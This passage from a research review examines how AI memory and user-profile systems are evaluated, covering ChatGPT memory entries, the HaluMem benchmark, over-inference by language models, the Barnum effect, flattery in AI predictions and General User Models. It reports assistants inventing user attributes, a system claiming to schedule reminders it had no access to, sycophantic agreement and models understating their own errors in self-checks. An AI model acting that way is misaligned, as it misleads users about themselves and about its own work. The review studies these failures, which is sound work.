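The check also revealed two reasons for low scores. Sometimes the user had uploaded a file that the judge could not see. For example, one entry gave the user's name, but the judge found no support for it in the user's message, which asked for a cover letter and had a file attached. In other cases, ChatGPT had gone a little beyond the message. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and got the entry "User likes Nirvana."

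Dash and colleagues do not report asking participants whether the entries were right, so the study measures grounding but has no fidelity ratings, and the two could differ. The Nirvana entry has weak support but is probably true, since most people who ask for similar bands like the original. Even an entry with perfect support can be false, because people exaggerate, write in character or ask on behalf of a friend.

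The missing ratings matter more because about half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal, and the user is usually the best judge of that. One entry recorded "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". The user may well have said this, but it would fit many people, so it could easily produce the Barnum effect.

Some entries also included information that OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save unless the user asks. About 7% contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health. That figure is rough because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

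### What memory systems miss

A study of stored entries cannot find the facts that an assistant should have saved but didn't. To count those, researchers need to start with a list of everything it should save. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) created such a list by inventing 20 users. Software generated a life for each one, with a job, relationships, health and tastes that changed over the years, and then wrote their conversations with an assistant. The list contains 14,948 facts. Human annotators read 700 of the conversations and rated 95.7% of the material they checked as correct.

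The researchers tested products that developers can add to their own assistants. They did not test ChatGPT or Claude. GPT-4o graded the results, which in the shorter version of the test were:

| System | Expected facts stored | Stored statements that were accurate | Changes recorded correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
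| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |

Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which did best on most of these measures.

The figures in the second column are hard to compare with the 9% of weak or unsupported entries in the ChatGPT data, although they look much worse. These systems stored many statements that were not on the list of expected facts, and most of the errors were among those statements. Stored statements that matched an expected fact were accurate 86% to 92% of the time.

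Chen and colleagues also included conversations in which the assistant said something false about the user, and the user neither confirmed nor corrected it. MemOS kept these remarks out of memory only 45% of the time. An assistant that stores such remarks can later treat its own mistakes as facts about the user. Memobase ignored 81% of the remarks, but it also missed most of the facts it should have stored.

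The systems had the most trouble with changes in a user's life. One invented user's health improved to "good" and later worsened to "poor", but the memory kept "good". In most failures, the system missed the change altogether, as it did here. Systems changed a memory wrongly less than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that a system often had no earlier fact to update because it had never stored one, so the low rate of wrong changes is weak evidence that these systems revise memories carefully.

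In a longer version of the test, the researchers added unrelated conversations until each user had about a million tokens of text. Mem0 then stored just 3.2% of the expected facts. MemOS stored 81.9%, more than in the shorter version, but it ignored only 29% of the false remarks. A system that saves more of the important facts will usually save more false information too.

These measurements rely on invented users because no one can write a complete list of what an assistant should remember about a real person. Real people also contradict themselves and drop hints, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for them. The finding that systems miss far more changes than they record incorrectly is more likely to hold, because a system can update only what it has stored.

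Missing facts are also the hardest errors for users to report. Users can object to a false sentence as soon as they read it, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing fact themselves. In the study by Sguerra and colleagues, the listener who noticed that reggae was missing played it regularly. It would be easier to overlook the omission of a new allergy the user had mentioned only once.

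### Attributes that nobody mentioned

An assistant can also make up facts about a user when it answers a request, even if its stored memory is accurate. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this in *The Personalization Mirage* using 150 invented people. They gave twelve language models three facts about each person, such as a job and a hobby, and then set six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift for the person, writing their dating profile and describing their apartment.

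A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted 143,616 claims from the answers into four groups. Suppose a user has said that she is a software engineer and goes rock climbing:

| Group | Invented example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates what the user said | She climbs | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step beyond it | She would use a chalk bag | about 32% |
| Stereotype: relies on a group the user belongs to | Her apartment is minimalist, like other engineers' | 10.5% |
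| Fabricated: has no basis | She is single | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two groups over-inference. Together they made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

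The models had only three facts to work with, and some of the tasks forced them to guess, so these figures do not mean that two-fifths of an assistant's memory is invented. When the task was to describe someone's apartment, which can't be worked out from a job and a hobby, 57.8% of the claims were over-inference, compared with 27.0% for the birthday gift. The same models were more careful when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer and give their evidence. The judge then rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences.

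An over-inferred claim lacks evidence but may still be true. Sun and colleagues gave each invented person a fuller profile that the models did not see, and they counted an unsupported claim as over-inference even if it matched that profile. A real engineer with a minimalist apartment might be impressed by the guess. People who fit a stereotype could therefore give unsupported claims high fidelity ratings, while those who don't fit it would see the mistake.

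Guesses do the most damage if they enter memory and stay there. In a small trial, the models kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 listed about 19 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the last. It also kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a person who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The trial had only two invented users, and the models were told to keep earlier attributes, so it shows that guesses can accumulate but not how often they do in real products.

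As a safeguard, a model could check its own claims before storing them. Sun and colleagues tested this by asking each model to label the claims in its own answers. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58.2%, more than the judge's 43.1%. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, though the pattern is uncertain with so few models. For most models, the self-check was fairly good at identifying which of the model's own answers had the most over-inference. A developer could use it to decide which claims to review first, but not to choose the most trustworthy model.

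### How users think memory works

Users can catch these errors only if they know the memory exists and where to look. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about memory in chat assistants, using ChatGPT as the main example. Most were students in their twenties, and several studied engineering or computing.

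Their ideas of how memory works fell into four groups. Some thought it lasts for a single conversation, and others thought their chats become part of the model's training data. A third group described a process that picks out important points and stores them separately, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved entries work. The rest, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they did not know.

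Users who think memory ends with the conversation have no reason to look for entries to correct. Others know about the feature but don't check it, like one participant who had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. If these habits are common, uncorrected entries may just be unread, and developers should not count them as approved.

Several participants doubted that assistants remember accurately. One had asked for changes to some code, but the assistant kept returning to the original requirements, and the person had to start again in a new chat. Another found that the assistant brought up old questions about combustion, their research subject, in unrelated coursework. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these accounts with any stored entries. They also note that participants mixed up different kinds of memory, and the code problem may have come from the text of that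 one conversation. The interviews are evidence of distrust and its causes, but they can't show how often memory is wrong.

Participants also wanted to see more of how memory worked. One complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memory it has used. The Sources feature, added later, partly addresses this. Another wanted a warning before new information replaced old, and the chance to refuse the change. Some were uneasy that the assistant had inferred things they hadn't told it, and wanted to see and delete those inferences.

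One person also asked for the system's confidence in each inference. That number would help only if it were calibrated, so that about 90% of statements marked 90% were right. Qwen3-8B's self-checks suggest that a developer would have to test the calibration against users' own answers before showing the number.

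## What a user's rating measures and how to control for vagueness

Comparing an assistant's confidence with users' answers works only if those answers depend mainly on whether the statements are true. A person who gives a profile 6 out of 7 may be judging its truth, but vague wording, flattery, a polished style or a few obvious facts can also raise the score. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, starting with descriptions of people based on personality tests.

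### Forer's experiment

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a conversation between Forer, a psychologist, and a nightclub graphologist, who read character from handwriting. The graphologist cited clients' agreement with the readings as proof. Forer answered that someone who had never seen the handwriting could get the same agreement.

Forer found the same thing in an experiment with 39 students in an introductory psychology class. The students filled in a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and ambitions of their ideal person. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at newsstands. One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

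The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4 and five gave it a lower rating. The mean was 4.26. They then marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted an average of 10.2 as true.

Students who accept such a statement may be right, because most people are critical of themselves at times. But they were wrong to credit the questionnaire, which was not used to write the sketch. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality.

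The experiment shows that a text can average 4.26 out of 5 without containing any information about the individual reader. A similar score for a language model's profile is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the person's record. The experiment cannot show how much higher a real description would have scored, because nobody in the class received one.

The Barnum effect is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online. Afterwards, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

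### Labels, flattery and style

The way a description is presented can also raise its rating. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed several experiments in which some people were told that a general description was "for you" and others that it was true of people in general. In most, the first group rated the same text as more accurate. A memory summary is always presented as "for you", since it appears in the user's own account.

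Flattery has a similar effect. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, measured it with predictions unrelated to the people who read them. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Lee told them that astrology, personality analysis and an AI system would each use this information to predict their future investments.

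In fact, Lee and colleagues had written the predictions beforehand, using ChatGPT to produce variations. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they would invest rationally and earn above-average returns. The other half read that they would invest impulsively and earn below-average returns. All of them then rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Lee's statistical model gives these estimates for the predictions with an AI label:

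| Quality | Negative prediction | Positive prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.83 | 5.20 | 1.37 |
| Personalised | 3.88 | 5.50 | 1.62 |
| Reliable | 3.39 | 4.30 | 0.91 |
| Useful | 3.72 | 4.53 | 0.81 |

Validity averaged 4.89 for positive predictions and 3.70 for negative ones across all three sources, before the model's adjustments. Lee reports the modelled difference of 1.37 points as a 36% increase, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same seven points ran from 0 to 6, the difference would still be 1.37 points, but the increase would be 48%.

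Positive wording raised participants' sense of personalisation most, although none of the predictions were personal. Participants also rated the astrology version 0.66 points less valid than the AI version, even though the two made much the same forecast after an opening sentence or two about their source.

The gap between positive and negative predictions may exist partly because the positive ones were true more often. Lee did not check the predictions against how people had played, and more participants may have been careful than impulsive. Even with random assignment, one statement could be true of more participants than the other. Dickson and Kelly report the same objection to earlier experiments, since changing a description from favourable to unfavourable also changes how many people it fits. Lee's study also covered only investing, and participants read each prediction once.

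Agreeable behaviour seems to affect ratings of conversations too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions, then had 200 people discuss policy questions with it and 198 get feedback on emails. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the standard version. But participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying.

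The versions told to agree with users got no higher ratings than the standard version, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. These ratings concern an assistant's manner, so they are only indirect evidence about profiles, but they suggest that a blunt profile could score lower than a gentler one with the same facts.

Polished writing may raise a weak profile's rating in the same way, and a fluent explanation may persuade someone to accept a statement they first doubted. A profile can also get a high rating by stating obvious facts. If Nadia has told an assistant that she is a nurse who likes dramas, a profile that repeats this will be true and specific, and she may rate it highly. But her rating wouldn't be evidence that the assistant had understood anything beyond what she told it.

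### Fortune-telling with language models

Two 2026 studies were about people in China who ask language models to tell their fortunes, often from their birth details. A birth date contains almost no information about someone's character or career, so when such a reading fits, the likely reasons are chance, general wording or details the user supplied.

In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about fortune-telling with the DeepSeek model on the social network Xiaohongshu. About 42.8% expressed belief in its accuracy, 17.8% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. One commenter, who studied financial management and ran new media for their student council, was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested careers in finance and social media.

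Li and colleagues attribute much of this belief to the Barnum effect and to people remembering the predictions that came true. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, since nobody in the study rated a reading made for someone else. People also chose whether to post, so surprising successes were probably overrepresented.

The second study included interviews with 20 users, who also tried a reading while the researchers watched. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of them noticed the model adapting its answers to their tone and expectations. Two said they expected this or were happy to accept it, because it gave them confidence and hope. Two others preferred a neutral tone, which they found more credible.

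Seven participants complained that readings were vague. Others read specific meanings into vague statements, such as one who took "pay attention to your kidneys" as advice not to stay up so late. Someone who does this may later remember the specific advice as the model's. The sample was small and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much vagueness or flattery raised participants' opinions of the readings. But some participants noticed the flattery and still welcomed it, so warning users about flattery may not be enough to correct their ratings.

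### Five controls

Researchers can reduce these influences by changing what people see and what they have to judge:

| Control | What the person does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy profiles | Rates their own profile and profiles of other people | A high score that almost any profile would get |
| Blind comparison | Rates profiles without knowing whose they are or who wrote them | The effect of a "for you" label or a trusted source |
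| Forced choice | Picks the profile that fits best | Differences in how generously people use the scale |
| Single-statement judgements | Marks each statement as true, false or uncertain | A good overall impression that hides errors |
| Repeated ratings | Rates the same profile again later | Passing moods and careless answers |

**Decoy profiles** work only if they resemble the real one in everything except the person they describe. The same model should write them all, at the same length and in the same tone. Otherwise Nadia might prefer her own profile because it is better written. If all the decoys describe horror fans, Nadia can reject them on that fact alone, and the rest of her profile goes untested. Decoys that describe other drama lovers make the test harder. Researchers have used decoys with music listeners.

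**Blind comparison** is difficult when a profile contains names, places or a job. Nadia would recognise the profile about a nurse in her town, which would have the same effect as labelling it "for you". Researchers can remove such details from all the profiles, but the test then covers only the remaining content.

**Forced choice** has a known success rate for guessing. With one real profile and five decoys, someone who chooses at random has a one in six chance of picking their own. If ten people chose at random, the chance that five or more would be right is about 1.5%. But people have to choose even when none of the profiles fits, so the correct profile may only be the least bad description.

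In an experiment by Greene, Harris and Macon, which Dickson and Kelly review, students chose between their real personality-test results and an inverted version that gave the opposite result on every scale. Senior and graduate students chose correctly more often than chance, but second-year students did not, possibly because there were too few of them to detect a small effect. In a follow-up experiment, second-year students did succeed, and they recognised their aptitude-test results better than their personality results. People may therefore be better at judging a profile's statements about their abilities than about their character.

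**Single-statement judgements** can reveal errors that an overall rating misses. Sixteen of Forer's students gave the sketch a perfect score, but only two accepted all 13 statements, so at least fourteen gave full marks to a description they did not fully accept. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of specific statements.

Users can still accept vague statements when they judge each one separately. Thirty-eight of the 39 students accepted that they tended to be critical of themselves. One remedy is to ask users both whether each statement is true and whether it is distinctive. In a study by Harris and Greene, students rated a generic description as more accurate than their real test results but less specific to them.

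People sometimes misjudge what is distinctive, though. In several other experiments in the review, participants thought a generic description was truer of themselves than of people in general. A safer method is to ask other people whether the statement is true of them. If 95% of viewers accept "You enjoy a well-told story", Nadia's agreement is almost no evidence about her profile.

**Repeated ratings** show how much a person's score varies when the profile stays the same. If Nadia's ratings often move by two points within two weeks, a one-point difference between two profiles is weak evidence that she prefers one of them. But repeating the ratings doesn't correct for a lasting preference for flattery. Reading a profile may also change how people see themselves. In another study in the review, people who read an astrological profile that called them dominant later rated themselves as more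 dominant on a personality questionnaire.

Researchers also need to collect each rating when it is due, rather than ask users to recall it later. Three weeks after the experiment, Forer asked 32 of the students what they had rated the sketch. Eight remembered a lower score than they had given, and none remembered a higher one. By then they knew that they had all received the same sketch, and Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem.

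Some of the fortune-telling users asked the same question several times and compared the answers. This tests the model rather than the person. If a model writes contradictory profiles from the same record, at least one must be wrong, but consistent profiles can all be wrong too. Agreement between different models doesn't prove that a profile is accurate either, since the models may share stereotypes.

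### The decoy-adjusted rating

Researchers can combine a person's ratings of the real profile and the decoys in one number:

decoy-adjusted rating = rating of own profile − median rating of the decoys

The median is the middle value when the ratings are in order. One decoy that happens to fit the person usually changes it less than it would change the average. Here are two invented people who each rated six profiles from 1 to 7:

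| Person | Own profile | Decoys | Median of decoys | Decoy-adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Second | 5 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | +3 |

The first person rated their own profile higher than the second person rated theirs, but also gave high scores to strangers' profiles. The second person's rating is therefore better evidence that the profile describes that person in particular. The calculation does not show why the first person scored the decoys highly. That person may be a generous rater, or all six profiles may be so general that they fit almost anyone.

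The adjusted rating can mislead on its own. Someone who gives their own profile 3 and most of the decoys 1 gets +2, although they think their profile fits poorly. If someone gives most decoys 6, they cannot get more than +1, however well their own profile fits. Researchers should report the original ratings as well. A forced choice can also help when most scores are near the top of the scale.

Decoys also do not control for flattery that suits one particular person. Nadia might give 6 to Profile A and 2 to equally flattering profiles of sports fans. Her adjusted rating would be +4, even though Profile A predicted her choices no better than guessing.

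### Errors that users can and cannot detect

Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept many general statements because the statements do fit them, and point out that people can often tell true from false feedback when it is specific. A high rating for a vague profile may show only that the researchers asked the wrong question. It doesn't show that people are simply gullible or that developers should ignore their ratings.

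People also know things about themselves that no record contains. Suppose Nadia's brother watches slasher films on her account every Friday, and a model infers that she loves them. Nadia would correctly reject that inference, but a prediction test on her account would support it because the held-out choices would include more of her brother's films.

A profile can also predict correctly but give the wrong reason. It might correctly predict that Nadia will choose short films but give a short attention span as the reason, when she actually chooses them because she works early shifts. The predictions will be good until she changes jobs, but a low rating from her could reveal the mistake before then.

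A low rating is most useful when the person explains it. Lee's participants gave lower scores to unflattering predictions, so a developer who sees only a score of 2 cannot tell whether the statement was wrong or just unflattering. Asking users whether a statement is false, out of date, or true but unwelcome would help to distinguish these cases.

Users are good at noticing wrong facts about their own lives. In Lin and colleagues' study, one person noticed that the model had miscalculated their age. In Li and colleagues' study, one commenter objected that DeepSeek described them as moving for school in a year when they had already graduated. Users can also recognise when a statement is really about a friend or relative, and when advice depends on circumstances that have changed.

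Users are worse at judging how often they do things. Nadia may sincerely deny that she gives up on subtitled films if she remembers the three she finished better than the ten she abandoned. A count from her viewing record would be more reliable if nobody else uses the account. Users also cannot confirm a forecast until the event has happened, so their earlier ratings measure only how plausible the forecast seems.

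Users also can't spot an unsupported claim that happens to be true, such as a lucky guess about the engineer's minimalist apartment. Sun and colleagues found that unsupported claims made up 44.8% of what models wrote about invented people who fit common stereotypes, compared with 37.0% for those who defied them. Models may therefore guess more about real people who fit a stereotype, and only a comparison with the record would show which true statements were guesses.

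## Users marking single statements about themselves

A General User Model, or GUM, is a list of statements about a person that language models write from what the person does on a computer. Each statement has a confidence score, and researchers can check these scores by asking the person to mark each statement right or wrong. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) did this with emails from 18 people and screenshots from five. It used open models much weaker than those of late 2026, so current systems may make fewer errors.

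### From a screenshot to a statement

The system first collects observations of the user. One version takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and a model that can read images describes what is on the screen and what the person is doing. The system can also take in other records, such as notifications or exercise logs, as text.

A privacy filter then checks each description against what the system has already inferred about the person's sharing habits, rather than a fixed list of forbidden topics. It uses a language model to assess factors such as the type of data, who would receive it and whether it should be shared further. For example, the filter would allow a professor's email about a conference but block a banking password.

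Next, a language model explains what the description suggests about the person, writes a statement, and scores its confidence from 1 to 10. It also gives the statement a decay score, because "User is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "User is a Ph.D. student".

The system then searches its list for older statements on the same subject. The search starts with a relevance score based on shared words and reduces it with age:

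adjusted relevance = relevance × e^(−2 × decay × age in days)

Suppose two statements are three days old and equally relevant, and their decay scores, divided by 10, are 0.1 and 0.4. The first keeps 55% of its relevance (e^−0.6) and the second keeps 9% (e^−2.4), so a higher score means faster fading. Elsewhere in the paper, Shaikh and colleagues reverse the scale, giving a statement about being a Ph.D. student a score of 1.0 as an example of slow decay. Under the formula, that statement would lose 86% of its relevance in one day.

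Finally, the system revises. If the search finds a similar statement, a language model rewrites the old and new ones together and scores the result again. In one example, the paper's first author had switched between a draft and a video of an ice cream recipe, and later sent recipes to a colleague:

| Stage | Statement | Confidence | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 | 4 |
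| New | User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting | 6 | 2 |
| Revised | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 | 1 |

Revision combined two fairly uncertain statements into one with the highest possible confidence, although the new statement claims more than either of them. Screenshots can show someone watching a video or sending a recipe, but "distracted" is an interpretation, and the person may disagree with it. Revision can also lower confidence when statements conflict. A statement whose confidence drops to zero stays on the list, but searches leave it out by default.

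### The email study

Each of the 18 participants exported their last 200 emails from Gmail's primary inbox, and three versions of the system processed them in order. The full version could search its earlier statements and revise them. The second had no search, so it could revise only recent statements. The third only wrote new statements from each email, without confidence scores.

Participants marked 30 statements each as right or wrong, ten from each version. They also compared the versions' statements in pairs and said which they preferred:

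| Version | Statements marked right | Comparisons won | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Revision without search | 73% | 46% | 0.36 |
| New statements only | 74% | 42% | no confidence scores |

The differences in accuracy could easily be chance, but the preference for the full version was statistically significant, so participants must have valued something besides accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues note that a system can be accurate by stating the obvious, for example that someone uses a computer. This also makes the 76% hard to interpret. Forer's students accepted about 78% of the statements in a sketch that was identical for everyone, and the email study had no decoy profiles to show how many statements written about a stranger participants would accept as true of themselves.

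Many of the errors came from the contents of the inbox. Some lists focused heavily on one part of a person's life, such as their finances or a recent purchase. In one case, the system treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests.

Participants could also skip statements that violated their privacy, and they flagged seven of the full version's 180. One participant, who was surprised to see friends mentioned by name, flagged two. The participant with the phishing email flagged three and complained that the statement was wrong. If the 76% leaves out all seven, counting them as errors would lower it to about 73%.

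### The Brier score

If an assistant's statements are wrong a quarter of the time, it helps to know which ones to doubt. The Brier score measures how close the stated confidence was to what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right statement and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a system makes four statements about Nadia. Two are right, with confidence of 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidence of 0.3 and 0.8. The squared differences between confidence and outcome are 0.01, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.64, which average 0.225. Most of the total comes from the last statement, which was confident and wrong.

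A perfect score is 0, and a system that gave every statement 50% confidence would score 0.25. If 76% of the statements are right, a system that gave each one 76% confidence would score 0.18, even though its confidence levels would not help anyone find the errors. The full GUM scored 0.17, only slightly better. The version without search scored 0.36, worse than giving every statement 50%. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that related emails are often far apart in an inbox, so a system that can revise only recent statements misses the connection.

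The full version's scores are more useful than one would expect from 0.17. Nearly all of their calibration error came from being too low, and participants accepted every statement with a confidence of 10. The scores therefore helped separate safer statements from riskier ones, and a developer could probably improve the Brier score by raising them. Shaikh and colleagues prefer scores that are too low over scores that are too high, because an assistant acts more cautiously when its confidence is low.

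### How 6.47 out of 7 fits with 76%

Participants also rated the statements 6.47 out of 7 for accuracy on average, which seems very generous given that about one in four is wrong.

The high average in the survey probably differs from the 76% partly because of the question's wording. The survey's only question about the statements' accuracy, answered on a seven-point scale, asked about those "with high confidence with respect to the context in the email", while the 76% covers statements at all levels of confidence. Participants accepted every statement with the top confidence score, so a high average for the confident ones is not surprising.

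The question also asked about the email, so it measured how well statements matched the email more than how well they described the person. One participant said, "The emails I get on this account are not representative of my life." This participant could reasonably give a 7 to statements that reflect the inbox well and still mark some of them wrong as self-descriptions.

The two results could differ even if both covered the same statements, as happened in Forer's class. A trivial mistake lowers a count as much as a serious one, while someone rating the whole list may overlook small mistakes or remember one impressive hit. Participants may also have been generous, because the researchers recruited them through personal contacts and their own workplace.

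For a developer, the count is more informative than the overall rating because an assistant usually acts on only a few statements at a time. If it retrieves a false one, it may give bad advice even when the user was right to call the whole list excellent.

### Five people and their screens

The second study used Gumbo, an assistant that builds a GUM from screenshots and offers help without being asked. Gumbo observed each of the five participants for a day without showing suggestions, and they then used it for four days.

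In a study by Shaikh and colleagues, users marked 79% of the sampled statements about themselves as correct. The system's confidence in those statements had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Shaikh and colleagues still describe the statements as calibrated and attribute the error to low confidence. The underconfidence could be large, since a system that gave every statement 45% would also score 0.28 if 79% were correct.

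Marking a statement right or wrong does not record how the participant felt about it, and some true statements were unwelcome. Three participants marked statements about themselves as right: one was struggling with bugs in a research project, one might be stressed by unread emails, and one was unhappy at work. The participant with the unread emails felt validated, but the one with the bugs found such statements judgmental. Another said they would hide statements about their abilities even if these were true, and asked to see only the suggestions.

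Gumbo does not show every suggestion it generates. A language model estimates the probability p that the person will value a suggestion, its benefit B, the cost I of a needless interruption and the cost S of staying silent when the person needs help. Gumbo shows the suggestion if:

p × B − (1 − p) × I > −p × S

Suppose Nadia has a wedding next week and Gumbo finds a place to rent a dress. With p = 0.6, B = 7, I = 3 and S = 5, the left side is 3.0 and the right side is −3.0, so Gumbo shows it. A film tip an hour before a deadline might have p = 0.1, B = 4, I = 8 and S = 1. The left side would be −6.8 and the right side −0.1, so Gumbo would not show it.

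Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One of the best was a moving plan that accounted for the person's roommate, budget and moving date. About another 21% were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, it reported scheduling reminders for a college sports game, but it had no access to the computer's notifications.

A low rating for a suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the statements it was based on were false. The study also did not test Gumbo without a GUM, so the good ratings do not show how much the statements contributed. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through someone else, and one said they would never have installed the software without the trust that came from that connection.

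### True, important and welcome

Later studies asked people to rate separate qualities of each statement, not just mark it right or wrong. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) adapted the GUM design to ChatGPT histories and used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to write the inferences. Eighteen people rated 215 inferences about themselves and gave 77.2% of them at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy. This is close to the 76% from the email study, but the samples differ. Each participant chose half of their inferences because they stood out, and the system added those it rated most sensitive.

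Participants considered 166 inferences accurate, but they did not think 23 of these were worth the system knowing. Fifteen made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one of these, the system took a detail from a job advert that a participant had pasted into ChatGPT and treated it as a fact about the participant.

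A statement can also be accurate but unwanted because it is dull. In *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine people rated GUM statements from −3 to +3. The statements averaged 1.72 for accuracy but −0.37 for revealing something important about who the person is. One statement was that a participant used a timer website as part of their work routine.

The researchers' own method looks for motives that connect many observations. For the same participant, it inferred that using productivity tools showed an intention to work, but that the participant often turned to them only after tasks had piled up. These statements averaged 1.17 for importance and 1.30 for accuracy, and the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. They would also fit many people, so the higher importance ratings need to be compared with ratings of decoy statements.

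The deeper statements seemed to change what an assistant offered. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks, half based on these statements and half on the immediate context. Both kinds scored 4.87 out of 7 for immediate usefulness, but the actions based on the deeper statements scored higher for meeting the person's underlying needs (4.60 versus 3.84).

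None of these studies tested the statements on held-out choices. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* but collected no fidelity ratings. They trained a separate model for each of 20 people on two weeks of phone use, then had it predict the person's next eight actions at many points in a later week. Each model also searched its own earlier notes about the person's habits. Another language model compared the predictions with what the person did, and judged 17.1% of all predictions and about 26% of the most confident ones to be at least a rough match.

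This task is much harder than picking one of two films, because people can do thousands of things on a phone. The notes resemble GUM statements, but the 20 people never marked them, so it is unknown whether the notes they would accept are also the ones useful for prediction.

### Interest labels rated by thousands of viewers

The largest of these surveys asked about much narrower statements. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* describes a system that writes short labels for people's interests on a Google video service with billions of users. The system writes one label for each group of similar videos. This grouping made the labels more specific, so that for one viewer the names of particular series replaced "bengali tv shows".

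For each of thousands of viewers in the United States, the researchers picked a group of videos at random and showed three of them. Viewers who remembered watching the videos then saw the label and answered two questions on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Over 80% chose one of the top two answers when asked how closely the label summarised the topic of the videos, and 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more videos about it.

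The first question mainly checks whether the label is grounded in the videos, so a stranger who had seen all three could answer it almost as well as the viewer. The second is about what the viewer wants to see. If Nadia watched three videos about repairing a dishwasher, she might find "dishwasher repair" an extremely close label and hope never to see another. At least 9% of respondents must have found the label close without being strongly interested in more.

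The second answer is still only a stated preference, because the survey did not check what people watched next. Leaving out viewers who did not remember the videos probably also raised both scores, because it would have removed many videos that played in the background or that somebody else watched on the account.

In a second survey, viewers compared the new labels with older ones based on a knowledge graph, a database of things and the connections between them. Of these viewers, 57% preferred the new labels, 23% preferred the old ones and 20% rated them equally. Dissatisfied viewers mostly complained that the labels missed some main interests, were based on occasional viewing, included outdated interests or repeated themselves. A rating of one label for three videos could not have revealed the missing interests.

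### The live test

The researchers also ran a live experiment for over 30 days, adding the labels to the recommendation system for some viewers and leaving it unchanged for others. The labels increased watch time by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both increases were statistically significant, but 0.04% of an hour is only about a second and a half. Most of the gain in watch time came from people who use the service less.

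This is only indirect evidence about the labels that viewers rated. To save time and money, the live system used a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and it grouped videos by how they look and sound. The survey used groups based on meaning, which had produced better labels in earlier tests. In the live system, a separate model also chose the videos, so the labels only narrowed the selection.

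For each label, the live system also suggested new topics that the viewer might like. Videos from these topics appeared about 41% less often than videos from the labels themselves, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they did appear. The new topics may have been better guesses about what people wanted, or the ranking system may have let through only the strongest unfamiliar videos, which would have raised their success rate even if the topics were no better. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because viewers rated only the labels that summarised what they had already watched.

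## Users judging a portrait of their values

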